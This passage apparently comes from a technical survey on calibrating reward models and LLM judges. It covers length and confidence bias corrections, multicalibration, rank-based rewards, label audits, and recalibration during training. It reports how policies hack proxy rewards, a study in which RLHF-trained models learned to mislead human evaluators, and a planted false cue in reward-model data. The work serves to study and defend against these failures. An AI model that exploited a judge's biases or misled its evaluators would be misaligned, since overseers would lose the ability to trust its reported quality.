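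Isotonic regression can map different scores to the same value, and these ties can change the result of optimisation. After strong optimisation on the original or Platt-scaled score, the judge's policy writes only top-bin responses, and the expert accepts 40% of them. The isotonic score is the same for the top bin and the one below it, so the policy keeps the reference policy's two-to-one mix of the two, and acceptance settles at 60%.

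Exponential tilting depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, so a strictly increasing map can change the optimised policy. If the map only shifts and stretches the scores, the effect is the same as changing β. Such a map is still useful because 1/β is the penalty per nat of divergence, in units of score. With β = 5, the objective subtracts 0.2 from the average score for each nat, which is 20 percentage points of acceptance if the score is calibrated. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gain in average score at the optimum equals 1/β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

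A curved map also changes how the policy divides its movement between prompts. Suppose responses score 0.5 or 0.7 on prompt A and 0.7 or 0.9 on prompt B, with both scores equally common on each prompt. According to gold labels, scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to true rewards of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.85. Tilting on the raw score with β = 5 raises the share of the better response to 73% for both prompts. Tilting on the corrected score raises it to 56% for A, where there is little to gain, and to 82% for B. The average divergence is about 0.11 nats with either score, but the true reward rises by 0.049 with the corrected score and 0.040 with the raw score.

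The effect is larger when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose a helpfulness model gives two responses 6 and 5, and a safety model gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The first response has the higher total, 6.2 against 5.9, because the helpfulness scores have the wider range. If 6 and 5 correspond to acceptance rates of 0.75 and 0.70, and the safety scores are already calibrated, adding the rates to the safety scores puts the second response ahead, 1.60 against 0.95. Balashankar and colleagues note that weighted sums often lead a policy to hack whichever reward dominates.

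Calibration can also make use of judges that look useless. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks of paired responses, calibrating on half of the pairs and repeating the split 100 times. Without calibration, removing weak judges could improve the results. After calibration, keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, by between 19% and 123% compared with keeping them all. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because calibration reverses its votes. Li tested fixed sets of responses, without a policy that could adapt to the panel.

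### Letting the map turn down

If responses get worse as the score rises past some point, the corrected score has to fall past that point. Replacing each score with the average gold label of its bin does this, which is why acceptance reached 70% with the corrected five-bin judge in the previous section.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a cruder way to reverse a score. Its method raises the reference policy's probabilities to a power α and multiplies them by exp(βS), where β can be negative. A negative β favours low-scoring responses, which makes sense if the proxy ranks responses in the wrong order across its whole range. The developer chooses α and β to maximise the average gold reward, so this correction needs gold labels too. Because β has the same sign for every response, it can't correct the five-bin judge, whose scores are right in four bins and wrong in the fifth.

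A calibration map can turn down in the right place only if some of the labelled responses have scores that high. The judge's top bin contains a tenth of the responses, and 100 labels there are enough to estimate its acceptance rate to within about 10 percentage points. Scoring takes little effort, so a developer can also score many responses and send only the highest for labelling. But in the two-feature example, the true reward starts to fall above a score of 5, and collecting 100 reference responses above that point would mean generating and scoring about 26 million. Isotonic regression normally extends its last value as a flat line beyond the labels, which removes the incentive to push the score higher but doesn't show where the true reward falls.

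### Correcting for length

Suppose a short answer scores 0.70 and a long answer to the same prompt scores 0.78. Among earlier responses with similar scores and lengths, gold labels average 0.68 for the short ones and 0.60 for the long ones. The raw score therefore ranks the long answer higher, although the short one is probably better by the gold labels. Any increasing function of the score alone would keep that ranking. A function that decreased between 0.70 and 0.78 would reverse it, but would also penalise short answers that score 0.78 and deserve it, so the correction has to take length as an input.

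Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage calibrator corrects the score using the response's length. The first stage fits a regression made of smoothly joined curves to predict the gold label from the score and the length, and uses the predictions only to rank the responses. In the second stage, isotonic regression maps each rank to an average gold label. The final scores therefore have the right average on the labelled data even if the first stage was badly scaled, and they never exceed the highest average gold label from the second stage. They follow the first stage's ranking rather than the judge's, so a longer response with a higher judge score can end up with a lower final score.

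The researchers split the labels into folds and predict each response's score with a model fitted on the other folds, so that a response's own label does not affect its score. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison of five policies on 4,961 prompts, adding length improved how the calibrated scores ranked the policies. The two-stage version ordered 94% of pairs correctly on average over all the label budgets they tried. They did not train a policy on the corrected score, so this is evidence only about comparing finished policies.

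Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without any gold labels. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

S(x, y) = S*(x, y) + b(length of y)

They estimate b at a given length by averaging the scores of responses with similar lengths, then subtract the estimate from the scores. Their preferred version fits a straight line to the scores around each length, giving more weight to responses closer to that length, then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

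The correction raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points, and strongly biased models gained the most. RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the model has to pick the better response. Corrected scores also helped when used to choose training pairs from five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions. Training on these pairs improved the policy's length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of policy and reward model.

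Without gold labels, the method can't distinguish a bias towards length from real quality that correlates with length. It assumes that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average. In the example above, if the reward model's averages are 0.70 for short answers and 0.78 for long ones, the method subtracts the difference, leaving a tie even though the short answers are better by 0.08. If long answers were better, it would still leave a tie. The resulting score has no average length preference, but it isn't necessarily calibrated.

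Huang and colleagues also fit one curve across all prompts, so their correction can fail within individual prompts, as the one Lamparth and colleagues tested did.

### Correcting for confident wording

A similar correction exists for stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on RewardBench responses that ended with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. Without ratings, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the better response in 92% of pairs. When the worse response had a random rating from 7 to 10 and the better one had a rating from 0 to 3, ArmoRM preferred the worse response in 59% of pairs. When the same response appeared with a high and a low rating, ArmoRM preferred the version with the high rating 97% of the time for good responses and 87% of the time for bad ones. A second model, Tulu 2, had a weaker bias towards high ratings.

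The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of better and worse responses, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each response. The training loss teaches the model to score the better response higher with high confidence than with low, and to do the opposite for the worse response.

Their second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average m of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

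r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

If m is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 with a confidence of 0.9 receives 1.9. An answer that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 with the same confidence, and 0.9 if its confidence is only 0.1. The policy gains by stating high confidence in high-scoring answers and low confidence in low-scoring ones.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with both methods and tested them on six sets of questions. Both methods reduced calibration error relative to standard PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On the school mathematics questions of GSM8K, PPO-M reduced Llama 3's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Calibration error here measures errors in the policy's confidence in its own answers, not in the reward model's scores. Neither method uses new gold labels, so PPO-C treats any answer that scores above the running average as good.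 If the reward model overrates a wrong answer, the policy still gets a higher reward for expressing confidence in it.

### Multicalibration

Correcting features one at a time can send the policy towards the next one, as the length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness in prediction, sets a broader target. The developer chooses a class of weightings c(x, y). A weighting can pick out a group, such as 1 for long responses and 0 for all others, or it can vary smoothly. The score f has to satisfy

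|E_ref[c(x, y) · (Y − f(x, y))]| ≤ α

for every weighting in the class, where α is a small tolerance. In words, the average residual must be close to zero however the class weights the responses. The full definition also requires this separately at each level of the score.

The developer can meet this condition by correcting the score repeatedly. Each round, they search the class for the weighting with the largest average residual and add a multiple of that weighting to f, stopping when the condition holds. With the best multiple, each round lowers the mean squared error by the square of the average residual, divided by the average of c². If the true reward and the starting score lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared error starts at no more than 1. If each weighting is also 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, and α is 0.05, each round lowers the error by at least 0.0025, so the process ends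 within 400 rounds.

The choice of class matters because the score's error on a new policy is the average of W · (Y − f) under the reference policy, as the previous section showed, and the probability ratio W is a weighting. If the class contains W for every policy that optimisation can reach, the average score of each of these policies is within α of its average true reward.

This directly limits the damage from optimisation. Suppose that, among the reachable policies, A has the highest average score and B has the highest average true reward. A's true reward is at least its score minus α, its score is at least B's score, and B's score is at least B's true reward minus α. A's true reward is therefore at most 2α below B's. Unlike the guarantee for calibration within prompts, this bound also holds for trained policies that are not exact tilts.

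In the two-feature example, the policy that raised only φ₂ has W = exp(2φ₂ − 2). The exactly calibrated score has an average residual of zero under the reference policy but −2.72 when weighted by this W, so a narrower class that omits this weighting can miss the error. Including the weighting would force the correction to use φ₂. A developer can't list all reachable policies, so in practice the class would consist of weightings built from features such as length, confidence and formatting. The check doesn't cover a policy that changes something outside that list.

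The number of gold labels needed depends mainly on how far the policies are from the reference policy. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 that is unrelated to W, and the developer wants to estimate the weighted average with a standard error of 0.05. This takes about 100 · E_ref[W²] labels from the reference policy.

| New policy | E_ref[W²] | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 100 |
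| Best-of-16 | 8.3 | 830 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Two-feature tilt, β = 2 | 148 | 14,800 |
| Two-feature tilt, β = 4 | 485 million | 49 billion |

Testing a million weightings at the same overall error rate takes only about eight times as many labels as testing one, if their W² is similar. The difficulty is the new policy's distance from the reference policy, because at large distances a few reference responses get nearly all the weight. If the developer instead labels responses drawn from the new policy, about 100 labels are enough at any distance.

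Landesberg and Narayan's check is much weaker than multicalibration. It tests only the average residual for each policy, and they point out that errors in subgroups or in the tails can cancel in that average. For finer guarantees, they suggest testing the residuals separately in each tenth of the scores.

### Ranks in place of scores

InfAlign uses "calibration" in a different sense. Balashankar and colleagues define the calibrated reward of a response as the probability that it beats a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt, according to the reward model, with ties counting half. A value of 0.9 means the response outscores 90% of what the reference policy writes for that prompt. It doesn't mean that a person would accept the response 90% of the time, and the calculation uses no gold labels.

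To estimate the calibrated reward, the researchers draw 100 reference responses for each training prompt and use the fraction that the new response beats as its rank u. With 95% probability, the error is below 0.14 for all responses to a prompt at once. This estimation took about 29% of total training time. The researchers then train with PPO on either u or a transformed rank such as e^(10u), which they chose for policies that will later be used with best-of-4.

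Their measurements of miscalibration also use ranks. They took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 reference responses to each of 10 prompts, and plotted scores against ranks. A model calibrated in their sense would give a straight diagonal line, but most prompts deviated clearly from it, by different amounts. The spacing of scores therefore varies between prompts, so a single KL penalty has a stronger effect on some prompts than on others. These deviations do not show that the scores are wrong. If 90% of the responses to an easy prompt are acceptable, a score that gives each response its true chance of acceptance will cluster near 0.9, far from the diagonal.

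Balashankar and colleagues tested the method by optimising PaLM 2 S policies, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the gold standard. Policies trained on plain ranks had better win rates at a given KL divergence than rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation. With transformed ranks, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best rival's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. Win rate depends on ranks, so training on ranks should give some advantage.

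Ranking discards information that gold labels would keep. If all responses to a prompt are equally good, their ranks still run from 0 to 1, and the policy diverges from the reference model to pursue meaningless differences. Ranks also don't show which prompts have good responses, information that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found useful in raw scores. Because ranking keeps the order within each prompt, the five-bin judge's overrated responses stay at the top.

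This makes one of InfAlign's results puzzling. The researchers planted a false cue in the reward models' training data by starting every preferred response with a set phrase, "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness and "Sure" for helpfulness. In the test data, they added the phrase to the responses people had not preferred, so a reward model that relies on it should choose wrongly. The calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy than the uncalibrated ones, which Balashankar and colleagues take as evidence that calibration reduces reward hacking.

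Accuracy on preference pairs depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. The paper's proofs show that exact rank calibration can't put a lower-scoring response ahead, so it can't correct a wrong choice. The estimate from 100 samples can produce ties, for example when both responses beat all 100, and a tie may count as half right. The calibrated models may also be separately trained networks whose errors differ. The paper doesn't say whether either of these produced the gain. The test also measures reward models on fixed pairs, not the behaviour of a policy trained with those models.

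### When an error helps training

Every correction so far aims to bring the score closer to the true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a more accurate score can make training slower. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In their simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes the logit of response y at the rate

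π(y) · (S(y) − average score under π)

The first factor makes the logits of common responses change faster than those of rare ones. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, so the excellent answer falls further behind the mediocre one. As the mediocre answer becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.5 and progress almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long.

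If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0, the average score is 0.01. The mediocre answer's logit then falls slightly, while the excellent answer's rises at a rate of 0.0099. Because of this error, training no longer moves towards the mediocre answer before the excellent one.

They also identify errors that make little difference. An overrated response is usually harmless if its score is still below the starting policy's average, because training doesn't favour it. Errors on responses that the starting policy almost never writes have little effect if training is short, but this protection weakens rapidly as training continues. Overrating a poor response as mediocre can be harmful, because training can shift the policy towards it temporarily even if the policy doesn't end up there.

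Shang and colleagues used these categories to develop a practical test of reward models, modifying ranking accuracy to weight mistakes by their likely harm. Across several datasets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, the modified measures usually correlated better with a policy's quality after training than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. They also found that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training if the starting policy writes them much more often than fully correct ones.

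The proofs assume a simple type of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The stall is a property of gradient training, so it doesn't arise with best-of-n or exact tilting, where a perfect score gives the best result for a given n or β. The result doesn't favour careless scoring either, because the helpful error lowers the scores of common, mediocre responses, and a developer needs an accurate score to identify them. InfAlign's e^(10u) transformation is designed to have a similar effect, giving the top-ranked response about 150 times the reward of one in the middle. This concentrates training on the highest scores, so a judge that is overconfident in its top bin would do more damage with the transformation than without it.

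## Checking and renewing calibration as the policy changes

Most of these corrections use gold labels for the reference policy's responses. These labels become less informative as optimisation moves the policy away from the reference, so a developer has to keep labelling the current policy's responses to keep the score calibrated.

### The transport audit

Landesberg and Narayan describe the transport audit as a routine that a developer repeats for each new policy:

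1. Run the new policy on a set of prompts and give each response its calibrated score, f.
2. Pick some of the responses at random and buy gold labels for them.
3. Compute the residual Y − f for each labelled response, and use a t-test to check whether the mean residual is zero.
4. If the mean is consistent with zero, keep the calibration. If not, refit it on labels from the new policy, or stop making claims about that policy's average quality.

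The sample has to be random, because labelling only the highest-scoring responses would measure the score's error on those responses, not on the policy's responses overall.

The number of labels depends on the size of the error δ that the developer wants to detect and on the standard deviation σ of the residuals:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an error of size δ. For δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the required sample size is 7.85 × 25, or about 200 labels.

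| What the developer audits | Mean residual | Standard deviation | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded gold labels, small error | 0.05 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Graded gold labels, larger error | 0.10 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Five-bin judge, reference policy | −0.05 | 0.49 | 750 |
| Five-bin judge, tilted with β = 5 | −0.21 | 0.54 | 50 |

The last two rows use the uncorrected judge from the worked example, where each gold label is either accept or reject. These labels vary more than graded ones, so detecting a small error takes nearly four times as many. But optimisation makes the error larger, and 50 labels from the tilted policy are enough to detect it.

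A score can pass the audit with a nonzero error. With 200 graded labels, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.035 either side of the estimate, and the audit would miss a true error of 0.03 about 60% of the time. Reporting the interval is more informative than reporting a pass. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy, but an audit with 50 labels reliably detects only errors of about 0.10 or more. A developer who audits four policies at once also needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of labels needed per policy from 200 to about 280.

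After a failed audit, the developer could add the mean residual to the policy's average score. This corrects the average but not the scores of individual responses, so Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting. The refitted calibration needs a new sample for its audit, because isotonic regression makes the residuals average zero on the labels it was fitted to and would always pass an audit on them.

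### Errors that the mean hides

Suppose that half of a new policy's responses have a calibrated score of 0.5 and half have 0.7, and that the expert accepts 60% of each. The mean residual is +0.10 for the first half and −0.10 for the second, so the overall mean is zero and the policy passes the audit. But the score no longer helps to choose between responses, because the expert accepts those scoring 0.7 no more often than those scoring 0.5.

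Testing the residuals separately in each score band would reveal this, but detecting an error of 0.10 takes about 190 accept-or-reject labels in each band. If a developer spreads 200 graded labels over ten bands, each band has only 20. With the threshold adjusted for ten tests, only errors of about 0.2 or more are likely to be detected. A few wide bands, including one for the highest scores, make better use of the labels because optimisation moves responses towards the top.

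Without collecting new gold labels, the developer can measure the share of the new policy's responses that score outside the range of the labelled data. Landesberg and Narayan suggest withholding claims about average quality if this share exceeds 5% and the map is flat at its ends. In the two-feature example at β = 4, this check would very likely flag at least half of the responses.

Calibration can also fail when only the policy's success rate changes and the judge scores correct and wrong answers as it did before. Suppose that half of the responses in the calibration data are correct, and that those scoring 0.7 include 7 correct answers for every 3 wrong ones. A new policy is correct only 20% of the time, which makes wrong answers four times as common relative to correct ones. Among its responses scoring 0.7, there are now 7 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones, so only 37% are correct.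 If the new policy's success rate is instead higher than that of the calibration data, its scores are too low.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, in which the first response won 51% of the time. When they changed that share to 30% or 70% in the calibration data only, their estimates were too low or too high by 0.14. An older method, which estimates how often the judge is wrong about each outcome, kept its average error below 0.007, but its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide as those of their method when the two sets of data matched. Training is supposed to change the success rate, so a calibration fitted once tends to go out of date even without reward hacking.

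### How well the audit worked on finished policies

In Landesberg and Narayan's main benchmark (audit results in the first section), the base policy was Llama 3.3 70B and the stronger model was Llama 3.1 405B. The unhelpful policy was the base model instructed to confuse and mislead users. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small model whose scores cost about a sixteenth as much as the GPT-5 gold labels.

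Calibration improved the ranking of the policies only slightly. Averaged over all sample sizes and label budgets, the raw judge ordered 91% of pairs of the five policies correctly, compared with 94% for the two-stage calibrator. With all 4,961 prompts and gold labels for 5% of them, the calibrator ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything.

The gain was much larger for estimates of each policy's average quality. The 95% confidence intervals based on the raw judge's scores never contained the true value, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. Intervals based on calibrated scores contained it 15% to 52% of the time when they treated the calibration as exact. Landesberg and Narayan reached about the intended 95% by repeatedly resampling the prompts, refitting the calibration on each resample and correcting each estimate by the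 mean residual.

The calibration itself is uncertain because it rests on few labels. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, it accounted for about 90% of the variance of the estimate. Landesberg and Narayan derive the best way to divide a fixed budget:

labels / scored responses = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(calibration variance / evaluation variance)

Here the variances are those that one label and one scored response contribute. In the benchmark, the cost ratio is 0.064 and the variance ratio is 0.45, which gives about 17%. The 5% budget was enough to rank the policies, but more labels would have measured their quality more precisely for the same money.

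They also tried reweighting the base policy's old responses instead of using new ones. These estimates ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, even after they adjusted the weights to raise the effective sample size above 80%. The base policy rarely wrote responses typical of the other policies, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable, since even the clone had an effective sample size of only 26% before adjustment. Logs from an older policy caused similar trouble in the Wordle study.

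Only the unhelpful policy failed the audit. Correcting its average by the mean residual of −0.31 gives about 0.48, well below the other policies' 0.75 or so, so it was still correctly ranked last.

A smaller test on programming problems used unit tests as gold labels. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the researchers fitted the calibration on code written by GPT-4o. Two other versions of GPT-4o passed the audit. A deliberately buggy policy failed, and so did GPT-4o mini, whose code the judge overrated by 0.065 on average. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the judge is biased towards its own code. The design can't confirm this, because GPT-4o mini also had a lower success rate than GPT-4o, which could explain the overrating.

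No policy in either test had been optimised against the judge, so the passes show that calibration can hold after an ordinary change of model or prompt, but not that it holds under optimisation.

### Agreement within a prompt

A judge can pass the audit and still be poor at choosing between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, then compared its choices with reference scores stored with the data. Two of the responses came from one policy, a third from the same model with a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger model.

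The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Choosing the response the judge scored highest gave 21% of the gain over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. That response was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Overall correlation is misleading because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. A judge that gave every response its prompt's average reference score would have an overall correlation of √0.81, or 0.9, but best-of-4 with this judge would pick a response at random. GRPO also ignores score differences between prompts.

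If scores and true rewards are jointly normal within each prompt, their correlation ρ is the average fraction of the possible gain that best-of-n captures. This is because a response with score s has an average true reward of ρs, when both are measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. The earlier example with equal amounts of true value and random error has a correlation of 0.71, so best-of-n captured 71% of the possible gain. Landesberg's judge should have captured 27% by this formula, but it captured less, at least partly because it used only about 20 different scores and two thirds of the pairs within a prompt were ties.

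Landesberg estimates that capturing half of the possible gain in this benchmark would take a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. Five judges from four model families, tested on 500 of the prompts, had within-prompt correlations from 0.23 to 0.70 and captured between 19% and 69% of the gain. All five had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Isotonic calibration raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain almost unchanged, as expected, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

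The benchmark mostly compares different policies, whereas best-of-n usually draws all its candidates from one policy. When Landesberg drew four responses to each of 24 prompts from a single model, the judge's overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the gain. The sample is too small to rely on the exact figure.

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can recover some of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's separate scores tied 59.8% of the time and captured 21.1% of the possible best-of-2 gain, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time and captured 61.2%. Where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, the direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. The results for both methods were inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately bad response.

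The advantage disappeared in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs of responses to each prompt. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini captured 12.3% of the gain by comparing pairs and 26.2% with separate scores. Over 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the kind of choice it will make in use. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

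Landesberg also looked for the best way to choose which prompts get gold labels. Choosing prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest produced estimates with 1.2 to 2 times the variance of estimates from randomly chosen prompts. The width of the judge's stated confidence interval was a better guide to which prompts would benefit from an expensive second evaluation, capturing 26% of the possible improvement over random allocation, compared with 5% for the score gap.

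### A calibrated judge during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration while a policy trained against it. The judge reads a problem and a response, then assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect" without generating text. They presented the two options in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled responses written by four other models, then froze it. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps of 256 responses each.

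They repeated the run with other rewards and tested every policy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with four attempts at each.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Rival judge | 75.5% |
| Their judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge never saw the correct answers, yet the policy improved as much as it did with the answer key. The run with a random reward rules out training alone as the cause of the gain. The comparison with the rival judge is less clear, because the difference of 1.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run.

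The rival judge used the same underlying network and was asked the same question. It took its probabilities from the model's prediction of the next token instead of from a specially trained output layer, and its scores went through the same calibration step. The experiment therefore compares two ways of getting a judgement from a model and doesn't show what calibration added. Platt scaling leaves the order of responses unchanged, so it could only change how strongly training favoured one response over another. The winning judge was FuturixAI's own, so the test was not independent.

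Both judges were less well calibrated on the 25,600 responses the policy wrote during training than on the labelled data used to fit the calibration. The calibration error rose from 0.048 to 0.074 for their judge and much more, from 0.062 to 0.141, for the rival. Their judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge, but a run of 100 steps may be too short for that to happen.

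On the 1,758 hard problems, the judge made the opposite error, giving an average probability of 0.28 when the true rate was 0.17. After 50 steps of training on these problems, the policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance. With partial credit for correct steps included, right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much weaker signal than the answer key's 1 and 0.

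A change in success rate would explain the direction of both errors. About 36% of the responses in the calibration data were correct. The policy did better than that on the full set of problems, where the judge was underconfident, and worse on the hard ones, where the judge was overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but did not test this during training.

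### Relabelling during training

Developers can recalibrate during training by repeating the audit and refitting the score. In the two-feature example, the true reward is φ₁ − 0.5φ₂², the score is S = φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, and the best straight-line calibration on the reference policy is 0.8S − 0.5. For the policy at β = 2, the calibrated score averages 1.5, but the true reward averages 1.0. About 80 gold labels from this policy are enough to detect the error, well before the true reward peaks at β = 4.

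If the developer refits the straight line on the policy at strength β, its slope is 0.8 − 0.2β. The slope is 0.4 at β = 2, zero at β = 4 and negative after that. By refitting repeatedly, the developer could therefore tell when to stop, at a peak true reward of 1.5. Refitting can't raise that peak because the score still combines the two features in the same way.

Retraining the reward model can do better. A linear model of both features, fitted on labels from the policy at β = 2, learns the score φ₁ − φ₂, because most responses now have a positive φ₂ and increasing it makes them worse. Tilting this policy further on the new score raises the true reward from 1.0 to 3.0, twice the previous peak. The new policy is 8.5 nats from the reference policy, compared with 10 nats at the earlier peak. The true reward then falls again because φ₂ becomes too negative, so the developer needs another round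 of labels.

The new score, φ₁ − φ₂, helps only near the policy that supplied its labels. If the developer tilts the reference policy on it, the true reward peaks at 0, lower than with the original score. A developer who restarts each round from the reference policy therefore has to train on both the old and new labels.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this loop for language models, using repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which a much larger gold reward model replaces people.

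A related theory comes from robotics and control, where a policy trains inside a learned simulator and exploits its mistakes. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026), the aim is to make the simulator accurate for whichever policy would expose its largest error:

minimise over simulators the maximum over policies of |real value − simulated value|

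This resembles an audit in which an opponent chooses the policy. Dann and colleagues show that finding the worst policy is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the simulator's error at each step. The developer can then collect real data in the states that policy visits, refit the simulator and repeat. They prove that a version of this procedure converges. In continuous control tasks, it reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. They suggest applying the method to reward hacking in language models, where the policy would search for responses with large residuals, but they did not test this.

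Agnihotri and Kapoor provide some evidence that a small number of new labels can improve a judge's calibration. Their calibration, fitted on mathematics, had an error of 0.142 on code. Refitting it on 100 labelled programs reduced the error to 0.090, and refitting helped in 19 of 20 random splits of the data. The test used fixed responses, so it leaves out the harder case, in which the policy learns to exploit the refitted score.

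Auditing takes few labels compared with the original training data. Auditing ten checkpoints with 200 labels each takes 2,000 labels, while contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. But a developer who releases the checkpoint with the best audit result will usually overestimate its quality, because of the optimiser's curse. Estimating its quality without this bias takes a separate set of labels.

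### When the gold labels are wrong

The main objection to relying on calibration is that gold labels are proxies too. If people supply the labels, a policy may learn to convince them instead of doing the task well. A score calibrated to their labels would then reproduce their mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training raised human approval of a model's answers while barely improving their correctness. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on question answering with a general reward model, by 6.0 points with one trained for the task, and by 14.3 points on programming. The evaluators also judged answers less accurately after training. On programming, the share of programs they judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted many more incorrect programs.

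An audit based on these evaluators would have missed the problem. Let G be the label that the evaluators give and Y the quality actually wanted. The error of a calibrated score under the new policy splits into two parts:

E_new[Y − f] = E_new[G − f] + E_new[Y − G]

The audit measures only the first part. If the score predicted a 14-point rise in approval and the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14 points, the first part would be zero, and the developer would count the whole rise as real.

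If evaluators are equally likely to be too generous or too harsh, whatever the policy writes, their mistakes average out and the developer only needs more labels. But collecting more labels won't average out mistakes that become more common as the policy changes, as wrongly accepted programs did.

Developers can audit the gold labels in the same way as the score, by comparing a random sample with a more reliable measurement that takes more work. If evaluators misjudge 45.7% of programs, for example, developers need to test about 350 programs thoroughly to detect a net bias of 0.10 towards approval. This is practical where thorough testing is possible, and developers have to repeat it as the policy changes.

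It also helps if the gold labels and the score make different kinds of mistake. In Landesberg and Narayan's main benchmark, the judge and GPT-5 received identical instructions, so any preference the two models share would not appear in the residuals. Unit tests, which they used in their programming experiment, aren't affected by a language model's stylistic preferences, though they can miss bugs.

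In the experiment with misled evaluators, models trained on a more accurate reward improved in correctness and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from optimising a flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself, and that a better score also protects the people who check it.

Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that their method assumes the gold labels reflect what people want, and they treat the choice of labels as a governance question that statistics can't settle. For mathematics and code, a developer can usually find a better measurement than a quick human judgement. For open-ended advice there may be no better measurement, in which case an audit can show only that the score still predicts what the raters would say.

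## Limiting the optimisation and scoring cautiously

Recalibration works only where a developer has gold labels, and during training the policy can start producing new kinds of response faster than people can label them. The developer can keep the policy close to the labelled responses, or lower scores that rest on little evidence.

### How large an unmeasured error can become

As an earlier section showed, the average error of a score f under a new policy is the reference policy's average of W · (Y − f), where W is the probability ratio. W averages 1, so moving to the new policy changes the mean residual by the average of (W − 1) times the residual's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

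|change in mean residual| ≤ √χ² · σ

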